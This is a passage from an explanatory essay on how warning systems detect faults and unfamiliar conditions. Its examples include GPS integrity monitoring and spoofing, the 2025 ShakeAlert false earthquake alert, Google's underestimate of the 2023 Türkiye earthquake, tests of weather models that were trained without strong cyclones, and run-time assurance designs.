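Small faults can still go undetected. If the third thermometer had read 23 instead of 24, the score would have been 6 and the average would have been wrong by one degree without any flag. Aviation engineers therefore calculate the integrity risk, the probability that the position is wrong by more than a safe limit and the test doesn't detect a problem. Joerger and Pervan calculate it for the worst possible fault, the one whose size and direction make an undetected dangerous error most likely.

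If the receiver can exclude a faulty satellite, the flight can continue. Otherwise, the receiver has to stop using satellite navigation whenever it detects a fault, perhaps in the middle of a landing. However, it might exclude a good satellite and keep the bad one. Joerger and Pervan show that exclusion reduces interruptions but increases integrity risk. A receiver that uses all four global constellations has 25 to 35 satellites in view instead of five to ten, which helps with the fit. More satellites also mean more faults, so the test interrupts more flights unless the receiver can exclude the faulty satellite.

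### When sensors fail together

All of this arithmetic depends on independence. If two sensors each err in one check in 1,000, and their errors are independent, they err together in 0.001 × 0.001, or one check in a million. Now suppose that 5% of each sensor's faults come from something that affects both, such as a shared power supply. The chance of a joint error becomes

0.05 × 0.001 + (0.95 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.000051,

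which is about 50 times higher. Engineers call this a common-cause failure: one fault makes several supposedly separate sensors wrong together. Nearly all of the total comes from the first term, so even a small shared part matters.

| Share of faults that affect both sensors | Joint errors per million checks |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| 0.1% | 2 |
| 1% | 11 |
| 5% | 51 |
| 20% | 201 |

Making each sensor ten times as reliable reduces joint errors only by a factor of ten if 5% of each sensor's errors still come from shared faults. If the sensors erred independently, joint errors would fall by a factor of 100. Adding a third sensor exposed to the same shared faults barely helps, because the chance that all three err together is still 50 in a million.

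The shared part is also hard to estimate from tests. In 10,000 checks, testers would see about ten errors from each sensor. With a 5% shared part, they would expect only 0.5 joint errors on average, so there is a 60% chance that they would see none and conclude that the sensors were independent. The tests also take place in the validated conditions. The shared part is probably larger outside them, because extreme cold, a power cut or a solar storm is likely to affect many instruments at once.

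Spoofing, in which someone broadcasts counterfeit satellite signals, can defeat cross-checks in satellite navigation. Receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM) measures only the part of the satellite distances that no single position could explain. If a spoofer changes all the distances to match one false position, that part stays the same and the test passes. Simon Innocent, a Honeywell manager quoted by the American business-aviation association NBAA, says the counterfeit signals overpower the real ones and produce "a whole consistent set" of affected signals, so comparing them with one another may give little basis for rejecting any.

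The FAA therefore calls RAIM only partially effective against this kind of disruption. It warns that the pilot may not notice anything wrong, and that air traffic controllers may be the only people who can tell that an aircraft is not where it should be. Controllers may be using radar that doesn't rely on the aircraft's GPS receiver. The FAA updated its interference guide in March 2026, and according to AVweb's *FAA Updates GNSS Interference Guide Months After First Release*, the guide emphasises cross-checking against sources other than satellites.

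Jamming, which drowns out the signals instead of imitating them, is easier to notice. IATA's *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference* (2026), a risk assessment by the airlines' trade association, reports about 1.5 million losses of GPS signal in about 30.7 million flights between August 2021 and December 2025. That total doesn't show how often aircraft received convincing false signals.

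Designers can also test for shared faults they know about. In *Reduced Subset Analysis for Multi-Constellation ARAIM*, Walter, Blanch and Enge (2014) propose position estimates that leave out an entire constellation, such as every GPS satellite, to cover cases where several of its satellites fail together. If leaving out a constellation shifts the estimated position too far, there is a fault in that constellation, even though its satellites agree with one another. This protects against a mistake by one constellation's operators, but not against a spoofer who imitates every constellation.

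### Why missile warning combines heat and radar

Two sensors of the same type tend to share weaknesses, so one way to reduce the risk that a single cause will produce false alarms in both is to use sensors that work on different physical principles. Missile-warning systems combine infrared satellites with ground radars. Sunlit clouds, the likely cause of the 1983 alarm, return no radar echo, and the Moon, which set off the false alarm on the Thule radar, doesn't look like a rocket rising from a missile field. For a false alarm to appear on both systems, two unrelated errors would have to occur at about the same time and indicate the same attack.

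The two kinds of data also have to reach the person reading the warning by separate routes, as the raw satellite data did in 1979. Otherwise one faulty computer could make both falsely show an attack.

Waiting for the second source leaves less time to respond. Soviet radars could give at most half as much warning as the satellites, so a commander who waited for them would have lost at least half the available time.

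The lack of a radar detection, which told Petrov almost nothing in 1983, becomes strong evidence later. Suppose an officer thinks an infrared alarm has a 50% chance of being real. During the first several minutes the radars would show nothing in either case, so the chance stays at 50%. Once the missiles should be in view, the radars would miss a real attack perhaps 1% of the time. If they still show nothing, the chance that the attack is real falls to

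(0.5 × 0.01) / (0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 1%.

These percentages are invented, but they show why a pipeline needs to know when its second source could first have detected the event.

Requiring both satellite and radar confirmation before any warning would also let an enemy stop the warning by blinding the satellites or destroying a radar. An ordinary breakdown of either would stop it too.

### Five stations and an earthquake that never happened

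Earthquake warning has the same conflict between speed and corroboration, on a scale of seconds. ShakeAlert, which the US Geological Survey (USGS) runs with universities and state agencies, warns people in California, Oregon and Washington. It uses formulas and rules that seismologists wrote rather than a trained network. An earthquake produces fast, fairly weak P-waves and slower S-waves that do most of the damage. ShakeAlert detects the P-waves near the source and tries to warn people further away before the S-waves arrive.

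A single seismometer can't trigger an alert. *ShakeAlert Version 3, Expected Performance in Large Earthquakes* (McGuire, Ulberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first detection almost always comes from the EPIC algorithm, which needs P-wave arrivals at four or more stations. Where stations are dense, the first alert usually goes out four to six seconds after an earthquake begins.

Just after 8:07 a.m. on 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert reported a magnitude 5.9 earthquake 23 km east of Carson City, Nevada, but there had been no earthquake. The system's own log, USGS's *Post-ShakeAlert Message Summary* (2025), gives the same magnitude for the first and last estimates and lists five stations behind the final message. The warning reached phones through the government's emergency alert system, the MyShake app, and the phones' own operating systems, including some phones in San Francisco, roughly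 200 miles away. At least one television station reported the earthquake as news. USGS soon cancelled the alert and deleted the event.

USGS officials, as well as the software, treated the agreement between stations as evidence that the ground had moved. On the day of the alert, they told KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, that at least four stations had detected ground motion. KQED's *False Earthquake Alert Likely Triggered by 'Something Out in the Field'* reported that the officials did not yet know what had caused the shaking and were looking for an unusual ground movement. As far as anyone has since reported, there was none.

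A week later, Graff (2025), in *After False Earthquake Alert, Lawmakers Demand Answers on How It Was Sent*, reported preliminary findings from Christie Rowe, director of the Nevada Seismological Laboratory, that a faulty power system at one station had contributed to the false alert. Angie Lux, a Berkeley scientist who works on ShakeAlert, said the malfunctioning station had caused data transmission problems and that the system should have discarded the bad data.

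USGS gave a fuller account on 13 January 2026. USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) describes the five stations as follows:

- Three produced false readings because of malfunctioning communications between Reno and the ShakeAlert processing centres.
- One had a malfunctioning seismometer.
- One, in an urban area, responded to local noise. This is common at such stations, but the noise is rarely strong enough to matter.

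The statement doesn't mention the power system. The two accounts may be compatible, because a power fault at one station could have disrupted a shared communications link, but USGS has not confirmed this. It called its analysis preliminary and does not appear to have published a fuller one by early December 2026.

The five stations therefore represented only three separate problems. Suppose each of five stations has a one in 1,000 chance of a false reading in a short period. If the faults are independent, the chance that at least four go wrong together is about five in a trillion. If three of the stations always fail together because they share a link, that one fault and a false reading from either of the other two are enough to produce four false readings. The chance is then 0.001 × 0.002, or two in a million, which is 400,000 times higher. The real probabilities are unknown, and with nearly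 1,700 stations of its own, ShakeAlert has many more ways for a coincidence to happen. A shared link also makes the false readings more likely to arrive at the same moment, which fits the software's criteria for a real earthquake.

The *California Earthquake Early Warning Business Plan Update* (2026), from the state's emergency office (Cal OES), says that about 30% of California's stations need maintenance in an average month, for reasons such as weather, pests, fires and vandalism. Much of this work is minor. But with so many stations, a broken seismometer somewhere is almost normal, and the main protection against a false alert is that the others don't fail with it.

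### What a better cross-check would have cost

One possible remedy is to count each communications link as a single vote. The stations in the false alert would then have had at most three votes, one short of the four needed. But under this rule, the system could never issue an alert in a remote area where every station sends its data through the same link. Sending the data by two routes would help more. Cal OES is connecting many of its stations to the state's microwave network, partly for this reason.

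The software could also count the stations that detected nothing. P-waves travel several kilometres per second, so within a few seconds a real magnitude 5.9 earthquake would have triggered many more stations around the first five. USGS says ShakeAlert already has safeguards against such false signals, but that they "proved insufficient in this case". The agency is changing how the software recognises and processes false triggers.

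Waiting for data from more stations shortens the warning, and how much that matters depends on where people are. The predicted warning times in the log were about 7 seconds for Carson City, 12 for Reno and 15 for South Lake Tahoe. McGuire and colleagues expect people to need 5 to 15 seconds to drop, take cover and hold on. If the earthquake had been real, a five-second wait would have left Carson City with about 2 seconds. The S-waves would have needed well over a minute to reach San Francisco at the wave speed those predictions imply, about 3.6 km per second, so there was plenty of time to check before waking anyone there.

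ShakeAlert already limits warnings to within 100 km of the epicentre for five seconds after the first alert, so that more data can correct a bad first estimate. This pause has worked well in real earthquakes. In 2023, the first estimate for an earthquake near Prattville, California, was magnitude 6.4, but it fell to 5.5 within five seconds, and the pause prevented unnecessary emergency alerts in Sacramento. The pause did not stop the false alert on 4 December from reaching San Francisco, because the estimate stayed at 5.9. McGuire and colleagues chose the five seconds based on the system's performance in 2021 and 2022 and wrote, before the false alert, that the value might need revisiting.

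An unchanging estimate is only a weak clue that something is wrong, because estimates for real earthquakes can also stay nearly constant. USGS's *Post-ShakeAlert Message Summary* (2024) shows that when a real earthquake struck 63 km east of Carson City a year earlier, ShakeAlert first estimated its magnitude at 5.7, which was correct, and later raised this only to 5.8.

ShakeAlert also uses a second physical measurement. About 950 satellite-navigation stations measure how far the ground has moved, and their data travel by a largely independent route. This helped in July 2019, when a magnitude 7.1 earthquake struck Ridgecrest, California, and the seismic data arrived late but the satellite data did not. However, the satellite algorithm starts only after the seismometers have triggered an alert, and it contributes a magnitude only if the seismic estimate is at least 6.0 and its own is at least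 7.0. It can therefore make ShakeAlert's estimate of a great earthquake more accurate, but it can't stop a false alert of magnitude 5.9. Letting it cancel alerts would probably not have worked either, because those thresholds suggest that its data are most useful in much larger earthquakes.

ShakeAlert runs a second seismic algorithm, FinDer, but agreement between FinDer and EPIC is weaker evidence of an earthquake than it seems. The software links their results partly by checking that they used nearby stations, so bad data from those stations could lead both algorithms to report an earthquake.

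MyShake said ShakeAlert had delivered more than 170 real alerts since 2019, and Lux said the December 2025 alert was the first mistaken one. SFist's *Another technical glitch caused false earthquake alerts to go out* (2026) reported that in March 2026, USGS's automatic detection system listed several more earthquakes in Northern California that had not happened. Their magnitudes were between 3.2 and 3.8, below the 4.5 at which MyShake sends an alert, so no phones sounded. Nothing published so far connects them with the December fault.

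### How a fused estimate can hide a disagreement

A pipeline can compare its sensors' readings only if it keeps them separate until the comparison is done. Many newer pipelines use learned fusion, in which one neural network receives the data from all the sensors and learns how to combine them. This often improves accuracy because the network can use patterns that no single sensor shows, but it can also remove disagreements between sensors before a monitor can measure them.

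In the simplest case, the network learns to average two sensors. Readings of 10 and 10 give 10, and so do readings of 20 and 0. A novelty monitor that receives only this average will not flag the second pair, even though the sensors disagree. A real network computes many features, and some might preserve the difference. But training favours features that help predict the answer. If the sensors nearly always agreed in the training data, the difference between them was almost useless for prediction, just as distinguishing cats from dogs was unnecessary for the task Li and colleagues' network was trained on.

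If two sensors always agree in the training data, the network can also learn to ignore one of them. Suppose the fused value is wa + (1 − w)b, where a and b are the two readings. If a and b are equal in every training example, the result is the same for any w, including w = 1, which ignores b. Ordinary test data would not reveal this, because the sensors agree there too. Developers can check for it by corrupting one input at a time and measuring how much the output changes.

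Combining sensor readings with sensible weights can still hide a fault. Suppose sensor A has an error variance of 1 and sensor B has an error variance of 4. The most accurate combination gives A a weight of 0.8 and B a weight of 0.2, and the standard formula gives the result a variance of 1 / (1/1 + 1/4) = 0.8. If A develops a fault and reads 20 units too high, the combined value is 16 units too high. The formula still gives a variance of 0.8, because it depends only on the sensors' usual errors and not on their current readings. A network trained to estimate the uncertainty of its output might do better, but only if its training data included disagreements like this one.

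Keeping a separate estimate from each sensor solves this particular problem. The innovation test on the two estimates gives 20² / (1 + 4) = 80, which exceeds the 99% limit of 6.63. The pipeline can keep the fused value as its main output and use the separate estimates as a monitor.

In ShakeAlert, the rule for combining estimates could suppress a useful one, even though it was written by engineers rather than learned by a network. Version 2 gave the EPIC algorithm's magnitude estimate much more weight than the FinDer algorithm's, even late in a large earthquake. EPIC uses only the first four or five seconds of P-waves from each station, which is too little to measure an earthquake that is still growing. McGuire and colleagues report that in the Ridgecrest earthquake, the combined estimate could not have reached magnitude 7.1 even if all the data had arrived on time. Version 3 keeps the algorithms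 separate and shifts the emphasis from EPIC to FinDer, and then to the satellite data, as an earthquake grows.

The same update made the first magnitude estimate more dependent on individual stations. To avoid underestimating large earthquakes, EPIC now gives more weight to the stations with the longest recordings, so one or two of the first four can dominate the estimate. McGuire and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the estimate more sensitive to a station with unusually large readings. EPIC still requires four stations to detect the earthquake, but their magnitude estimates don't have to be consistent. USGS has not said whether the new weighting affected the false alert in December.

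Separate estimators can miss events that are visible only in a combination of readings, as with the ward patient whose heart rate and breathing were each within range but did not fit together, because each estimator receives only one of the readings. Sensors can also disagree when neither is faulty. In fog, a camera may detect nothing while a radar correctly detects an aircraft, and a test based on the camera's clear-day accuracy will flag a fault every time. The camera's estimate needs a wider error range in fog, but setting that range requires knowing how accurate the camera is in conditions where few people have tested it. Separate estimators can also share errors. If developers train both on the same labels and the labels are wrong for some kind of event, the two estimates will agree on the wrong answer, and the test will pass.

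## Warning of events larger than any in the past data

A monitor that rejects unfamiliar inputs can reject an event that the pipeline was built to detect. The strongest earthquake or cyclone in a region's history is unlike all the earlier ones, so it will probably get a high novelty score. Data from a broken sensor will also get a high score, and sensors break far more often than such events occur. Suppose a pipeline receives ten very unfamiliar inputs a year from faults, and one every 50 years from a record-breaking event. A monitor that suppresses all of them will be right 500 times out of 501, but the one input it wrongly suppresses will come from the worst disaster in those 50 years. Testing would probably not reveal the problem, because a ten-year trial has an 82% chance of containing no such event.

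The pipeline can also fail when it has no monitor. A model or formula fitted to moderate events may give an ordinary estimate for an enormous one, so the pipeline issues a weak alert or none. Operators then get almost no hint that anything is wrong, just as when a pipeline stops producing alerts.

### Türkiye, 2023: a magnitude 7.8 earthquake estimated at 4.9 or less

Google's Android Earthquake Alerts system uses the motion sensors in phones. When a phone that is charging and lying still detects a sudden movement, it sends the reading and its rough location to a server, which looks for the pattern of an earthquake across many phones. In 2023 the system had two alert levels. "Be Aware", for weak shaking, was an ordinary notification. "Take Action", for moderate or stronger shaking, filled the screen and made a loud noise even if the phone was silenced. According to The Decoder's *Google waited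 over two years to admit its earthquake alerts failed*, the system relies on classic signal-processing rules, although Google is adding learned models.

On 6 February 2023, a magnitude 7.8 earthquake struck south-eastern Türkiye. It and a second large earthquake nine hours later killed more than 55,000 people. BBC's *Google failed to warn 10 million of Turkey earthquake severity* reports that Google's alert system estimated the first earthquake's magnitude at between 4.5 and 4.9. Each whole step in magnitude means about 32 times as much energy, so even the higher estimate understated the energy released by a factor of about 22,000.

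| Alerts | First earthquake, as sent | First earthquake, simulated later with the revised algorithm | Second earthquake, as sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take Action | 469 | 10 million | 8,158 |
| Be Aware | About 500,000 | 67 million | Just under 4 million |

Most people were asleep, and only a "Take Action" alert would have woken them. It could have given up to 35 seconds of warning. BBC reporters spent months in the affected towns looking for someone who had received one before the shaking, and found nobody. Google told them in 2023 that the system had "performed well". Its researchers explained the failure two years later in a paper in Science, *Global earthquake detection and warning using Android phones* (2025). As The Decoder summarises it, there were three causes:

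- The system analysed too short a stretch of data to capture the earthquake's full strength.
- Too many phones sent unreliable readings, for example because someone had moved or dropped them.
- The weaker alerts made phones vibrate, and the vibrations confused the detection algorithm.

Google says it has since fixed all three. The last fault was unusual because the pipeline's own alerts corrupted its inputs. A test that replays recorded data without sending alerts would miss it.

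A short stretch of data is a problem because a great earthquake takes time to develop. *Smartphones enabled up to 58 s strong-shaking warning* (Finazzi, Bossu and Cotton, 2024) reports that the break was 350 km long and lasted nearly 80 seconds. In *Exploring end-to-end earthquake early warning performance in large earthquakes*, Marcou, Lux and colleagues (2025) replayed recordings from Turkish seismometers through EPIC, the fast algorithm in the American ShakeAlert system. EPIC first estimated a magnitude of 5.6 after 4.6 seconds and peaked at 6.7 after 12.6 seconds. It tracked the first part of the break well, but its four-second window missed the spread to the main fault. An algorithm with a longer window reached 7.5, but only after 40 seconds.

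Noisy readings and vibrating phones probably account for much of the error in Google's estimate of 4.9, because a short window does not seem enough to explain it. EPIC's window was also short, but its estimate was off by about one unit of magnitude, compared with Google's three. Earthquake Network, a smaller phone network, recorded peak movement over just three seconds. It estimates magnitude from the median of those peaks, using a formula fitted to past earthquakes. Finazzi and colleagues report that it detected the earthquake with 20 phones and sent its alerts 12.8 seconds after the earthquake began. It warned 382 users within 141 km to expect strong shaking, and some had up to 58 seconds before it arrived.

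Seismologists disagree about how well the first seconds of an earthquake predict its eventual size. Finazzi and colleagues found that phones recorded stronger early movement in larger earthquakes. They cite studies of nearby recordings that agree, but some studies of distant recordings do not. Their formula was originally based on only a few large earthquakes. It also gave a radius for strong shaking that was too small to include Antakya, where the destruction was extreme. Users there got about a minute's warning, but the alert was for moderate shaking.

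Earthquake Network then missed the second earthquake. In the hours after the first, its Turkish users increased from 33,000 to 225,000 and overloaded its servers. The failure came from a load greater than the pipeline was built for, not from the detection method.

Alerting people at a lower level of expected shaking can limit the damage from a low estimate. In simulations by Marcou and colleagues, EPIC still gave some places with strong shaking up to 20 seconds of warning when its estimates were too low, provided it alerted everyone who was expected to feel weak or light shaking. However, this approach also sends many more alerts for earthquakes that do no harm.

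### Later tests of the revised system

The 10 million simulated alerts are weak evidence that the revised algorithm works in general, because Google's researchers revised it after studying the same earthquake. A fairer test came on 23 April 2025, when a magnitude 6.2 earthquake struck under the Sea of Marmara, near Istanbul. The system detected it in 5.3 seconds and alerted more than 16 million users, according to *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts* (Mousavi, Robertson and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google's own researchers in Nature Communications. The study's summary gives 90% true positives and 99% precision.

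Those percentages apply only to "Be Aware" alerts. The system's "Take Action" alerts missed 99% of the roughly 8 million people who experienced moderate or stronger shaking. The other 1%, about 117,000 people, could have received one, but only 7 to 18 seconds after the shaking arrived. Most had already received the weaker alert, which was useful at lunchtime but would have woken few people at night. Mousavi and colleagues acknowledge that judging the system by its "Be Aware" alerts obscures critical gaps in its performance.

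The cause was a final magnitude estimate that stuck at 6.04, which made the "Take Action" zone so small that it lay mostly over the sea. An error of 0.16 is small by the system's standards. *Android Earthquake Alerts* (Stogaitis, 2025), a post on Google's research blog, reports that the median error of the system's first estimates had fallen from 0.50 to 0.25 over three years. That is progress, but the median depends mostly on the many smaller earthquakes and would hardly change if the system failed on every great one.

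A much larger test came on 24 June 2026, when earthquakes of magnitude 7.2 and 7.5 struck Venezuela about 39 seconds apart. The Next Web's *Google earthquake alerts warned 11.4M before Venezuela's quakes* (2026) reports that the system treated the overlapping waves as one large event and sent nearly 1.4 million "Take Action" alerts, about 3,000 times as many as for the first Turkish earthquake. This suggests that the revision improved how the system handles large earthquakes. However, the figures come from Google, and they count alerts sent, not the share of people in danger who received one in time. The Week's *Can Google predict earthquakes?* (2026) describes screenshots showing an estimated magnitude of 6.2, which may have been an early value.

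### A weather model that had no strong cyclones to learn from

The Android failure had several causes, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of size. *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports a controlled experiment that isolated it. A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but absent from the historical record. The researchers created artificial gray swans by deleting strong storms from the training data of FourCastNet, a neural network that forecasts the world's weather in six-hour steps.

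Sun and colleagues used ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model. They trained on the years 1979 to 2015 and tested on 20 of the strongest cyclones from 2018 to 2023. They measured strength by sea-level air pressure, which is lower in stronger storms. In the tropics, a pressure below 988 hectopascals (hPa) roughly indicates Category 3 to 5 on the hurricane scale, and one below 970 hPa indicates Category 5.

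| Training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Everything | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| A random 25% removed, but all strong storms kept | About the same |
| The 25% of samples with tropical pressure below 988 hPa removed | Failed to reach Category 5 |
| Strong storms removed only in the western Pacific | Some skill there, matching the full model for 3 of 13 storms |
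| Strong storms removed only in the North Atlantic | Some skill there |

The random removal shows that the smaller training set did not cause the failure. Sun and colleagues also trained each version five times from different random starting points, for 25 networks in all, so that the result would not depend on one unlucky run.

Hurricane Lee, in 2023, is an example of this failure. Each network was run from 51 slightly different starting conditions, giving 255 forecasts per version. In almost all the forecasts from the full version, the pressure fell below 970 hPa, as it did in the real storm. Every forecast from the version without strong storms had Lee weakening at first and then slowly recovering, and the predicted pressure stayed above 980 hPa for all five days. Someone relying on that version would have prepared for a moderate Category 3 storm.

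The same thing happened across all 20 storms. Starting from a weak storm, the restricted version forecast the first day of strengthening with some skill, but the forecast strengthening then slowed sharply near 988 hPa, the limit of its tropical training data. Starting from a storm already past that limit, it forecast weakening. Yet it predicted the storms' paths, weaker cyclones and everyday global weather about as well as the full version. A developer who looked only at the usual accuracy scores would have had no reason to prefer either version.

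Several plausible monitors would have struggled here. An ensemble monitor detects disagreement, but all five restricted networks were wrong in the same direction. A range check on pressure alone would have flagged nothing, because the training data still included winter storms outside the tropics, which often have pressures below 988 hPa. Those storms did not help the model, since tropical cyclones draw their energy from warm, moist air and winter storms from temperature contrasts, so pressure and wind are related differently in the two. A monitor would have to check pressure together with latitude or wind.

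A check against the laws of physics would not have separated the good version from the bad one either. In a real cyclone above the lowest layer of air, the inward push of the pressure difference nearly balances the outward forces on the rotating wind:

g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV

Here g is gravity, Z the height of a surface of constant pressure, r the distance from the storm's centre, V the wind speed around the centre, and f a number that depends on latitude and the Earth's rotation. The ERA5 storms satisfy this equation. Within about 200 km of the centre, forecasts from the full and restricted versions violate it to a similar degree, so a monitor based on it would flag good and bad forecasts alike.

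The results for single oceans are more encouraging, because the networks could apply what they had learned from strong storms in one ocean to another, even though their inputs implicitly contain location. A storm unlike any recorded in Florida may therefore still resemble storms from elsewhere in the training data. An event counts as new to the model if nothing with similar physics appears anywhere in that data, so checking local records isn't enough.

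### Do newer weather models do better?

Sun and colleagues chose FourCastNet, an early model, partly because it takes little compute to train. They expected other models that learn in the same way to have similar limits, but did not test any. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) compared three newer learned models with IFS-ENS, the physics-based ensemble of the European weather centre ECMWF, on 178 cyclones. The learned models produce a range of possible forecasts instead of one.

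The learned models were clearly better at predicting storm positions. One of them, FGN, gave the observed path a higher probability than IFS-ENS did for about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that qualified for this comparison. The learned models' relative advantage was also larger around cyclones than across the globe, which is evidence that they do well outside ordinary weather too.

However, FGN and GenCast, another of the three, tended to underestimate peak winds at short and medium range, while the average error of IFS-ENS stayed below 10%. Developers had trained both models first on ERA5, which understates cyclone winds, and then on a second dataset with stronger winds. The intensities the models forecast still stayed close to those in ERA5, so ERA5 seems to limit how strong a storm they will forecast.

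These results neither confirm nor contradict the earlier experiment, because Chalumeau and colleagues tested the models as their developers had trained them, with strong storms in the training data. Accurate path forecasts are also weak evidence that a model can predict unprecedented strength, because the large-scale winds that steer cyclones are not rare, and even the restricted FourCastNet got the paths right. For record-breaking weather in general, Chalumeau and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues that found substantial shortcomings in learned models. I expect the limit to be weaker in the newest models than in FourCastNet, but we can't assume it has gone until someone repeats the deletion test on them.

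### Testing with the extremes left out

Developers can run a similar deletion test on their own pipeline before release. They choose a level of severity, remove every training case above it, retrain, and test on the cases they removed. They also have to remove neighbouring moments of the same event, or the model will still learn from them. To see how much of any drop in performance comes from the missing extremes, they can compare the model with a control trained after removing the same amount of data at random.

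Developers can also use the removed cases to test how often the novelty monitor rejects extreme events, which ordinary data can't show. If the monitor rejects 60% of these cases, developers should expect it to suppress a large share of real alarms during a record-breaking event.

The deletion test requires retraining, which takes a lot of computing. Each FourCastNet version took about a week on four graphics processors, so all 25 took around 700 processor-days, and newer models need more. For a system of fixed rules, testers can instead replay recordings of a great earthquake that weren't used to set the rules, much as Marcou and colleagues did with EPIC. The deletion test is also better evidence about the training method than about the finished model. The finished model is trained on all the data, so its limit is higher, and the test only suggests that it will behave the same way when it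 reaches that limit.

When the record contains too few extreme events to hold some back for testing, researchers can try to construct them. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) started with Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. They made small changes to the storm's starting conditions in a weather model until the simulated storm followed a path like that of Hurricane Sandy in 2012. Its lowest pressure was more than 20 hPa below Sandy's. Such storms could serve as test cases or training data, but they are only as realistic as the weather model, and there are no observations to check them against.

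### Signs of trouble while the pipeline is running

A learned model's forecast can usefully be compared with that of a physics-based model, which applies the same equations to weak and strong storms, so its limits do not come directly from a list of past examples. Chalumeau and colleagues' results suggest that the learned model is more likely to be right when the two forecasts differ on the path. If the physics-based model predicts much stronger winds, however, forecasters should take that seriously even when the learned model has the better average score. Learned models run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster, but cyclone forecasts look days ahead, which leaves time to run a physics-based model, and weather centres already do so. Earthquake warning is too fast for this comparison, and the nearest substitute is a second algorithm that uses a longer stretch of data.

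Another sign is an estimate that stops changing near the edge of past values, as the restricted FourCastNet's did near 988 hPa. Developers can store the most extreme value in the training data for each kind of event and flag any forecast that levels off near it. Levelling off alone is weak evidence, because many real storms peak at Category 3.

Repeated errors in the same direction are more convincing evidence. A model with a limit on the intensity it can forecast will repeatedly predict too weak a storm while new observations show it strengthening. Suppose its pressure forecasts are normally accurate to within 5 hPa (one standard deviation), and four successive six-hourly readings each come in 10 hPa lower than forecast. Each error is two standard deviations, so a cumulative-sum chart with an allowance of 0.5 would add 1.5 each time and pass a threshold of 5 at the fourth reading. That takes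 a day, which may be too long, since Hurricane Lee's winds increased by 85 miles per hour in 24 hours. Sun and colleagues call for early signals that a weather model is failing, but do not propose one.

### Wentworth's proposal for a warning with no real examples

All these tests need at least a few extreme events or a trustworthy way to simulate them, and a nuclear-attack warning system has neither. In *The Moonrise Problem*, which builds on Cantwell Smith's argument about specifications, John Wentworth asks what mathematical proof about such a system would justify relying on it in situations nobody planned for. He offers a list of one assumption and two properties, but says he is not sure it works.

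He is willing to assume that some future model already predicts well in unfamiliar conditions, because a model that doesn't is "probably not that dangerous (yet)".

The first property is that the model has found a real pattern, meaning that any better model would have to agree with it wherever its predictions have been correct so far. General relativity, for example, gives nearly the same answers as Newton's theory where Newton's theory works. He calls the second property convergent factorization. If a pattern is real and useful for prediction, many different systems should store it as a separate internal variable, because mixing it with other information would interfere with its use. Ideally, the proof would cover human brains as well as the model, which would link the model's variable for a nuclear attack to the human concept without labelled examples.

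The cyclone experiment is a reasonable test of the capability assumption for one existing model. The restricted FourCastNet failed it, predicting ordinary weather well but unprecedented storms badly. Wentworth could fairly reply that he is describing a technique that does not exist yet. But his reason for making the assumption does not suit a warning system. A model that predicts poorly may be harmless when nobody depends on it, but a poor warning system is dangerous because people may stay where they are when it reports a severe storm as moderate.

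The first property would not fill this gap. All the FourCastNet versions agreed closely and were right about everyday weather, but they disagreed about Category 5 storms. Agreement in familiar conditions doesn't show that models will be right in unfamiliar ones, so any conclusion about unfamiliar conditions depends almost entirely on the assumption.

There is some support for the second property. A network that can apply what it learned about Pacific storms to Atlantic ones probably represents the storm partly separately from its location. This evidence is indirect, because Sun and colleagues measured forecasts and did not look for such a variable inside the network. The transfer also depended on training data that included strong storms from another ocean. Nuclear war has no comparable set of events to learn from, so the closer comparison is the version of the network trained without any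 strong storms.

Wentworth also acknowledges that even if the variable matches the human concept, the concept may stop making sense. In his example, someone in a world of cars and trucks starts building every kind of vehicle in between, so the two labels no longer divide the new vehicles. He argues that such a breakdown is at least detectable in principle, and that the system would presumably report an error and bring in a human.

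Detecting that the system is outside its validated conditions would itself be a check for novelty, and a real event can also look new. A missile attack might combine cyberattacks, blinded satellites and weapons that did not exist when the model was trained. The system might then report an error as the attack began, and an officer would have a few minutes to decide whether an attack was under way.

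## Choosing what the pipeline does when its validity is in doubt

Designers need to decide in advance what happens to an alert when a monitor reports that the pipeline may be outside its validated conditions, because a warning of an earthquake or a missile leaves almost no time for discussion. They have five main options, and real systems have used all of them.

| Option | Example | Main drawback |
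|---|---|---|
| Send the alert with a flag | A GPS receiver with too few satellites to check its position still shows the position, with a message that the check is unavailable | People may ignore the flag |
| Hold the alert for corroboration | ShakeAlert limits its first warning to within 100 km of the epicentre for five seconds while more data arrive | People have less time to take cover |
| Switch to a simpler validated method | Software in a fighter jet takes over from the pilot when a crash is imminent | The simpler method can do less |
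| Hand over to a person | In 1983 a Soviet officer had to validate satellite warnings before they went to the main early-warning centre | The person may know no more than the software |
| Shut down | The University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020 | Real events draw no alert |

Designers can also combine them. ShakeAlert warns people near the epicentre at once and holds the alert for everyone else.

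### A simple controller that takes over

In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A pull-up warning sounded, and an instructor in another aircraft radioed three times. A system called Auto GCAS then rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

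Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, use this rescue to introduce run-time assurance, a design that puts a safety mechanism between a controller and the machine it controls. The main controller can be a person or a complex program that nobody can fully verify. It proposes an action, u_des, and the mechanism passes on an action, u_act. In the version called Simplex, the mechanism chooses between two controllers:

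u_act = u_des if the backup could still keep the machine safe afterwards; otherwise u_act = u_backup.

An alerting pipeline has to switch to its backup method while there is still time for the backup to help. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit the wall yet, but no brakes could stop it in time, so a monitor that triggered only on a collision would be useless. Similarly, if a pipeline's backup takes 20 seconds to produce an estimate and people need 10 seconds to take cover, the pipeline has to switch at least 30 seconds before the shaking arrives.

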